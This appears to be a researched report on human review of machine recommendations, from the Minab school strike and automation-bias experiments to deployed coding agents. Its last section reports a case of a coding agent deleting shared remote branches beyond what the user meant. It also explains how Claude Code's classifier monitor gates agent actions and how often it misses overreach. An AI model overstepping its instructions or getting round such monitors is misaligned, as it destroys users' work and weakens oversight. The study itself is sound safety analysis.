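| Iran, 2025 | Israel | 12 days | 900 | 75 |
| Yemen, 2025 | US | 52 days | Over 1,000 | 19 |
| Iraq and Syria, 2014–15 | US-led coalition | First 6 months | Over 3,000 | 17 |

The record of 1,000 targets a day is the combined total for two air forces. American forces alone struck about as many targets a day as Israel did in Gaza, but that was about 26 times the rate of their own campaign in Yemen a year earlier. Militaries also define a target differently, so small gaps between figures in the table mean little.

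Airwars infers from the pace of the strikes that AI probably helped to fill the American target lists. Another explanation, from CSIS, is that on the first day US forces were working through a list that Central Command had kept for years. CSIS suggests that the pace later fell partly because the list ran out and new targets take time to identify and validate. If so, the safety of the first strikes depended on how well people had kept the old list up to date, since nobody had to find and vet 1,000 targets in a day. CSIS also credits the Maven Smart System with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces could strike on a first day. Both explanations could be right if the software mainly helped staff to rank prepared targets and match them to weapons.

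### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US military has published no account of how the school became a target, so the sequence of events below relies on evidence that varies widely in strength.

| Step | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site changes, 2013 to 2016 | Builders wall the school off from the base | Satellite images that several news organisations examined |
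| The database entry stays the same | The US target database still lists a military site | Unnamed officials |
| An analyst notices, 2019 | The analyst records the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| Later reviews | Staff approve the entry again without correcting it | Press reports, and a senator's letter that relies on them |
| Warnings | Senior commanders bypass warnings that the intelligence is old | Three unnamed sources |
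| Last check before the strike | Reviewers look at the target again within 48 hours of the attack | Inferred from normal practice |
| Approval | A commander, usually a three-star officer, approves the strike | Inferred from normal practice |
| Strike | At least one American cruise missile hits the school | Video, missile fragments and partial official confirmation |

A preliminary military inquiry concluded in March that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike, according to officials quoted in a New York Times report that the Oman Observer republished as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he would not say that the United States was responsible. President Trump has said he does not think it was.

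Anyone who looked closely at the site could have seen the change. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and reports an outdoor play area in images from 2017. Reuters found the school's website and an entry in a local business directory. But the location was confusing. The Associated Press found that the school and the base still shared an outer wall, and Cooper described the school to Congress as an active Guard base. A school is not a legitimate target just because it is next to a base, or even inside its outer wall.

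The target database was badly suited to recording such changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains it, and each entry is assigned to an agency that is supposed to keep it current. One person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that for Minab this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, so even an insider was unsure who was responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, long before planners had AI to help them build target lists, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

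The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had made a successful check and reported the change, but in a tool that target developers did not use, so the result did not reach the people who needed it. Commander Carlson's judgement on the USS Sides also failed to reach those who needed it, because he kept silent.

Senator Tim Kaine's office complained in a letter that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised a concern. If the reviewers all started from the same database entry, their checks were not independent and would tend to miss the same errors. The age of the pictures only partly explains the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that they were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years. The reviewers may have looked at the pictures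 too quickly, or seen a naval base because the database listed the site as one.

Accounts also differ on what the entry said. One person told The Washington Post that it identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and was unsure whether the missile had hit the wrong building. The preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which supports the view that the building was misclassified. In that case, the missile went where its crew sent it, and the failure was in vetting the target, so better aim would not have saved the school.

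### The bypassed warnings

The most serious allegation, reported by Cohen, is that senior officers bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets and included repeated requests for fresh verification.

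This account rests on three anonymous sources who spoke only to CNN. The New Arab and other outlets repeated CNN's report without confirming it separately. The sources have not said how many targets carried a warning, which affects how to judge the decision. If nearly every entry was old, almost all of them would have carried warnings, and commanders could not have used the warnings to tell that this building was riskier than others. If only a few dozen entries carried warnings, staff could have re-examined them all in a day.

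Even in the first case, there was probably time to check. If all 1,000 first-day targets had needed a fresh look, and each had taken an hour, fifty analysts working eight-hour days would have finished in two and a half days. The United States chose when to begin the war, so commanders could have reduced the time pressure. They had some reasons not to wait. A delay might have lost them the element of surprise, and planners had added hundreds of other sites in the preceding weeks, which also needed attention. The volume of targets may have overwhelmed the staff, as one person suggested to The Washington Post. But a naval base cannot move, and commanders could have first struck the targets they had checked and left the others for later in the week.

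Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It is hard to call a check unfeasible when it would have taken an hour and used a picture the military already had or could easily get. American doctrine also includes the optional vetting by intelligence agencies described earlier. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The newspaper could not establish whether Central Command had asked for it.

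### Two accounts of AI's part in the strike

Critics quickly blamed AI because Central Command was using Maven with Anthropic's Claude. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, attributed the strike to human error instead. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter what they knew in the database. The base was a deliberate target that people had probably put on the list long before, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

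Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing officials familiar with the unpublished Pentagon investigation. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the investigators found outdated intelligence and a wrong classification, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Albergotti's sources explain how a school came to be listed as a military site, and Bloomberg's also explain why nobody removed it before the strike. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* describes a process that fits both accounts. Specialist analysts designate a building years in advance, and it may go unreviewed until a strike is considered. Planners can then use Maven, including its AI tools, to generate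 a list of targets from the database. If the process worked this way, people made the original mistake and software could have carried it into the war plan.

Sources still disagree about how much AI mattered for fixed targets. People familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that Maven had suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates, a larger role than Albergotti's sources described. These accounts do not establish what Maven did in the Minab strike. CBS News could not verify whether anyone had used Claude for the strike, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in it unclear.

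Bloomberg's account has the advantage of coming after investigators had interviewed people involved, whereas Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike. However, "heavy reliance" could mean two things. Planners may have assumed that a target on Maven's list was sound, which would be automation bias. Or they may have used Maven to assemble a list faster than anyone could check it, while knowing that the data was old. The second explanation fits the bypassed warnings better, because people overrode automatic alerts that were correct. The same commanders could have relied too heavily on the software's list and still overridden its warnings, since both saved time.

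Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. That is plausible for software that compares old and new images or searches the web, but wrong for software that builds a list from the target database, where the school would appear as a military site. By Albergotti's own description, reviewers normally asked for an automated comparison of images, the check most likely to reveal the playground, only after noticing something odd about a building.

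### Kabul in 2021

People in a hurry can choose the wrong target even when no machine has generated a list of targets, as happened in the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. During the evacuation of Afghanistan, three days after a suicide bombing at the airport, American officers expected another attack. They followed a white car for hours, took its driver for a bomber and fired a missile at it. The driver worked for an aid organisation, and the strike killed ten civilians. The Air Force inspector general later attributed the mistake largely to poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

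Haste, or at least the belief that an attack was imminent, was therefore enough to cause a disaster without a target-generating system. In the Kabul strike, officers formed a wrong belief on the day and kept it through hours of live video, which they misread. The Minab mistake, however, had been in the database for about a decade, through years when nobody was in a hurry. Haste explains why the last opportunities to correct it failed, when one current picture might have been enough to save the school.

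The Kabul strike does not show that automation was harmless in Minab. To isolate automation's effect, an investigator would need to compare two campaigns with similar time pressure and data, only one of which used machine-generated lists, and no such pair is available. The cases also differ in scale, because in Kabul several people considered a single decision for most of a day, while the school in Minab was one target among a thousand.

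Automation could have made a difference simply by increasing the number of targets struck. Suppose that each entry on an old list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a civilian building that nobody will recognise before the strike. A force that hits 100 targets on the first day has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one such building. If software allows it to hit 1,000, the chance rises to 63 per cent, even if staff check each target as carefully as before. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the tenfold increase matches the one CSIS credits to Maven.

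### Cuts to the civilian-harm staff

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created at Congress's direction in late 2022, was supposed to help prevent such strikes. Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report that The Intercept (2026) obtained. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of harm.

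Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped it from updating the no-strike lists. A second former official, who was anonymous, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. A Central Command spokesman denied that the command had only one person working on civilian harm, according to TribLIVE, but gave no number.

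The cuts cannot have caused the original error. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, before the centre existed, and Bryant said that the no-strike lists were well known to be out of date while he worked there. With 40 people, the centre might have reached this school before the war, or it might still have been working through other cities. But the cuts removed one of the few groups whose job was to look for protected buildings instead of targets. Such a group starts with a different question and often uses different data, so it can provide an independent check that another reviewer of the target folder cannot.

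### The unfinished assessment

In the chain described at the start, the military checks the result after each strike, and what it learns can prevent the next mistake. By early July, it had not finished this check for the Minab strike. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and that these already indicated American responsibility. In the third stage, DIA analysts would normally review all the relevant images and intelligence, but nobody had ordered them to, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

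A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed someone outside the agencies involved. That is a reasonable argument for an independent investigator, but it does not explain why Central Command restricted the interview material to a handful of officers while its forces were still bombing Iran. Other commanders could have used the material to look for the same error in their own lists. Cohen's sources suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A year earlier, a DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims, and Hegseth later dismissed the agency's director.

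The outside investigator submitted a report in April. The official told Cohen that Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the process. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure from Congress, but by late September the Pentagon had published nothing. After the Kabul strike, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Minab investigation may well be more complicated because it covers a decade of records, but that does not prevent the military from admitting that it fired the missile.

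The number of other mistakes is also unclear. Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend reviewing 39 incidents described in a New York Times article, and that only Minab matched an American strike. If that is right, one is a low number for a campaign that had hit thousands of targets. But this was a quick review by the command that had carried out the strikes, and it covered only incidents that journalists had found. Iran had shut down the internet and kept out most foreign reporters, so the newspaper may have missed other cases.

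### More AI to check the intelligence

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

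Checking against public information is the most promising part, because a school's website or a map listing does not come from the military database and can expose its errors. It could also help analysts decide which entries to examine first. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 listed buildings have become schools or clinics. If the software flags 18 of those and 5 per cent of the others, analysts will have 517 buildings to examine. Only about 3 per cent of the flags will be correct, but examining 517 buildings is far more practical than examining 10,000. A warning based only on age would not narrow the search this much if most entries are old.

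An enemy could exploit the new check by inventing a school online to protect a base, so it is sensible that Maven cannot remove a target by itself and that an analyst must review each conflict. But Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If an analyst confirms that a building is a school and nobody updates its entry, the next planner will start with the same mistake, as happened after 2019.

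The stricter refresh procedures may matter more than the software, but the military has not published their details. On 28 February, the target-development platform reportedly already had warnings that the intelligence was old. Commanders who could bypass those warnings to save time could also bypass the new flags, unless the procedures now stop a strike until someone has resolved the flags.

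## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

After the Minab strike, investigators had to work out how much haste, old data and trust in software had each contributed. Experimenters can vary one of these factors at a time. They also know which recommendations are wrong, so they can directly measure how often people catch the errors.

### What people miss when a machine is watching

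Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began much of the research on automation bias in the 1990s, using simulated flight tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of 80 students who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

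Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. But they did better overall than students without it. The table below gives average numbers of correct responses, and its middle row is calculated from the other two.

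| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six. If they behaved the same way with a worse aid, the net benefit would disappear once the aid was wrong on about one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be unreasonable for a crew deciding whether to fire a missile.

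The students followed the aid even though they thought it could be wrong. On average they estimated its reliability at about 81 per cent, below the actual 94 per cent. Students who thought it erred more often tended to make fewer mistakes, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a co-pilot did not significantly reduce either kind of mistake, and neither did telling students they must verify instructions or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The co-pilots could see the correct gauges, so shared bad data cannot explain why they helped so little. They also had multiplication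 problems to solve, and each student may have relied on the other to watch.

Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who normally flew highly computerised aircraft. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures in a simulated flight, and nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning that other instruments contradicted. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

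### Consent, exception and the number of things to watch

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports on the missile simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, in which performance fell when operators supervised 16 missiles. The 42 participants were trained US Navy personnel. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators redirected them to new targets. Performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. By the earlier queueing formula, a new case at that load waits more than twice as long as a review takes.

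That experiment varied the load, while *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared types of review. Its 12 participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, review by consent or review by exception. The software's advice was always right for half of them and wrong 5 per cent of the time for the others. Participants performed clearly better with review by consent than with either alternative. The sample was small, however, and participants may have had enough time to approve everything with only four drones, whereas the usual argument for review by exception is that operators sometimes don't.

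A simpler display can reduce a reviewer's workload, but it may also remove information the reviewer needs. Cummings and colleagues showed military personnel two tools for assigning missiles to missions. The personnel generally agreed that a detailed table caused too much work, but felt that a graphical summary with a smarter search gave too little information to understand the problem fully. These opinions were preliminary and don't show how often reviewers would catch errors with either tool.

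### Experience with AI, and short deadlines

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

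People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people become overconfident about AI when they know a little about it, and learn its limits as they find out more.

However, changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, because the advice may be right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about who catches its errors. It also can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds obscured more of the aircraft too.

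*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested time pressure more directly, with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an estimate from a working AI system. The AI made substantial errors on about half the images. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

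| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements changed to match wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Experts who had the AI's help were more accurate in a hurry than experts working alone without a time limit. But on the medical question of whether tumour cells made up at least 25 per cent of the sample, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Experts changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29.

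The evidence that errors were larger under time pressure is weak, because it comes from only 38 cases that varied widely. A gap that size would appear by chance about one time in five. The increase in reliance is better supported. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary inconsistency. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. Recent experiments that vary the number of AI recommendations each person must check are harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Rejecting a recommendation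 also takes extra work when a reviewer can approve with one click but must write an explanation to reject.

### When errors are rare

More accurate software makes wrong candidates rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16 per cent when one screen in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. They also decided more quickly that there was nothing to find when tools were rare.

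Applied to 1,000 candidates, these rates would give the following results.

| Wrong candidates | Share missed | Escaped errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

The number of wrong candidates falls fifty-fold, but the number that checkers miss falls only about twelve-fold. The effect could be larger or smaller when people check target folders, since that task differs from finding a hammer on a screen.

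The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because obvious mistakes, such as a cow labelled as a tank, are the easiest for developers to fix. Wolfe's volunteers looked for the same kinds of object however often those objects appeared, so the results include only the effect of rarity.

A similar problem occurs when people monitor instruments. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, found that participants were worse at noticing an automated system's failures when the system was 98 per cent reliable than when it was 87 per cent reliable.

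### Planted test items

Researchers can measure how rarity affects detection in real work by planting cases whose answers they know. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to a breast clinic's normal work over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where cancer was common, and missed 12 per cent. They knew that the session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

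Planting more errors could also help reviewers catch more real ones. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed. A short burst of searches did help when half of them contained a target and participants immediately learned whether they were right. In a later study by Wolfe and colleagues of 125 newly trained American airport screeners, screeners also detected more threats after such a burst. However, the burst mainly made people more willing to report a threat, so it is also likely to increase false alarms.

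Suppose that ten of 1,000 real candidates are wrong. Adding 100 planted errors would make one candidate in ten wrong and give reviewers a tenth more work. If the miss rate then fell from 30 to 16 per cent, as in Wolfe's first experiment, reviewers would miss 1.6 real errors instead of three. They would probably reject more good candidates too. Planted errors scattered through a shift also might not work as well as a concentrated burst with feedback.

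Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring the catch rate. If reviewers caught 84 of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 75 and 90 per cent. But if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or reviewers learn to recognise them, the measured rate will be too high.

### AI-generated battle plans

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) tests software that proposes battle plans. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), battle managers in the first round worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with prototype AI tools. Because the AI run came second, practice could account for part of any improvement. Officials published more figures for the next two rounds.

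| Round | Task | AI tools | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds; one tool's options were 70 per cent valid | 3 options in 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce courses of action | Plans in under a minute; the best tool's were 97 per cent valid | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent valid |

The accounts of DASH 2 seem to conflict. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked on the programme, said the software produced ten options and people produced three. He also said that not all of the AI's options were workable.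 For example, a tool might choose an infrared weapon when cloud would stop the weapon from working.

The two counts may cover different things, such as a single problem and a whole session. Both accounts of accuracy can be true if people also proposed many unworkable options, but officials did not publish a validity rate for the human options in DASH 2.

Speed without high validity would create a lot of checking. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of one tool's solutions were valid, over 1,800 would be invalid. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000 solutions. But nobody needs 300 solutions to one problem, so a tool that reliably picked the best few would avoid most of this work.

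*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports a much better top score in DASH 3, 97 per cent. It quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. The task was different, and 97 per cent was the best tool's score, not the average, so this does not establish that the same software improved from 70 to 97 per cent in two months.

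Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The best tool's developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form their software could use. The human planners worked under deliberate stress on unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting ship, with about 20 pages of new material. Their 48 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how well an experienced staff plans a familiar mission. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

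DASH also has no published figure for how often operators catch the AI's invalid plans. People who make valid plans only half the time may struggle to recognise invalid ones, although checking a plan can be easier than writing one. The organisers could measure this by recording which of the AI's invalid plans operators rejected.

Later rounds have added little evidence on accuracy. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI functions that identified objects, matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and generated plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one officer said the team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken, but the data analysis was unfinished. If each function were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91 per cent of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates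 joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent round and reports that good tools can free up operators' mental capacity, but gives no figures for speed or valid plans.

### More cancers found with less reading

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is the strongest evidence that AI can reduce human checking and improve the result. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and any areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

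Interim results showed that AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, comparing the cancers found at screening with those doctors diagnosed before the next screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
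|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms, but the number found between screenings fell by only 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is very good evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers without missing more, but weaker evidence on how many women benefited from the additional diagnoses.

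Several conditions made this possible. A person still looked at every mammogram, and the second radiologist's time went to the cases where cancer was most likely. A larger share of those cases were cancers, which reduces the problem of rare targets. Mammograms are fairly standardised, nobody is trying to deceive the software, and developers can train it on past cases with known outcomes. During the trial, the hospitals also did not use the time saved to screen 44 per cent more women.

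A recall is also much less drastic than a strike. When radiologists suspect cancer, the woman returns for more images and, if necessary, a biopsy. These independent checks happen before treatment. Doctors later find many of the missed cancers, so hospitals can learn whether the arrangement works.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) measured how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong, which the trial did not. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 82 and about 45 per cent. The two studies are compatible because, as with Skitka's students, people can be easily misled by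 wrong suggestions and still do better overall if wrong ones are rare enough.

### Volunteers and trained crews

Many automation bias studies use people who have little stake in the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like their normal work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its counts are only approximate, but the pattern is a good reason not to apply error rates from paid online workers to military crews.

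Expertise does not remove the problem. Airline pilots, radiologists and pathologists followed wrong automated advice in experiments on tasks close to their own jobs, and trained airport screeners, like volunteers, missed more targets when targets were rare. More experienced radiologists and pathologists did better than less experienced ones. It is reasonable to expect trained crews to make the same kinds of error, probably less often than volunteers on the same task, but the experiments do not provide a reliable error rate for crews.

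Differences between the laboratory and the field could also make crews do worse than volunteers. Volunteers don't fear that a missile is about to hit them, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. They have no commander demanding more targets, and they rarely do the task for months. Most experiments include many machine errors so that researchers can measure the response within an hour or two. Skitka's students encountered 12 errors in 67 minutes, which gave them far more reason to distrust their aid than a crew that sees one error a month.

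## What records from deployed AI agents show about human review

Developers who use AI agents may check proposed actions for months on projects they care about, which volunteers in experiments rarely do. Their tools can also log each decision. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic and concern its own agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs software. Anthropic gains commercially if customers let the agent run with fewer interruptions.

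### One action from request to effect

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, some on the user's computer and some on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

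In Claude Code's manual mode, the user sees such a command and approves or rejects it. In auto mode, software first checks the action against a fixed list of harmless ones, such as reading a file, and allows any on the list. It also allows edits inside the project's own folder, because version control, a record of earlier versions of the code, lets the user inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including the delete command, goes to a classifier, a second AI model. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a more careful one on any action it flagged. If the second check also flags the action, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool stops and prompts the user.

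| Step in the chain | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | The agent reads the request, files and the results of earlier commands |
| Picking out a candidate | The agent proposes a command |
| Checking | The list of harmless actions, then the classifier |
| Deciding | The classifier allows or blocks; the user decides after repeated refusals |
| Acting | The command runs |
| Checking the result | An engineer reads the finished code before it joins the shared program |

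A hospital missing from a no-strike list loses its protection, but a harmless command missing from Claude Code's list only gets an unnecessary check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and a record of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files the agent read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to influence the classifier to approve its actions. This makes the check more independent than that of a Maven analyst, who sees the software's label before judging the picture. However, the classifier also lacks information that would help it judge an action. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

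In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. At these rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones, a precision of 17 per cent. Such low precision would be very bad for a list of targets, but here a false alarm usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

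### Approving almost everything

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to the account of how Anthropic built auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97 per cent and argues that many users were clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish that, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently reading those. They may have rejected plans more often than commands because developers have more opinions about how to build a program than about a routine command.

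The workload makes reflexive clicking likely. Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day in response to the prompts. According to another Anthropic report, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or about four hours per working day. At 200 prompts a day, one would appear every 72 seconds, often in the middle of other work.

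To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. Two figures in the results below, 137 and 110, were calculated from the published totals.

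| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. People caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands. People might do better if they saw only a few prompts that the classifier found doubtful, but the study did not test that.

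The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation. Some of the fall could also come from differences between testers, since those who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

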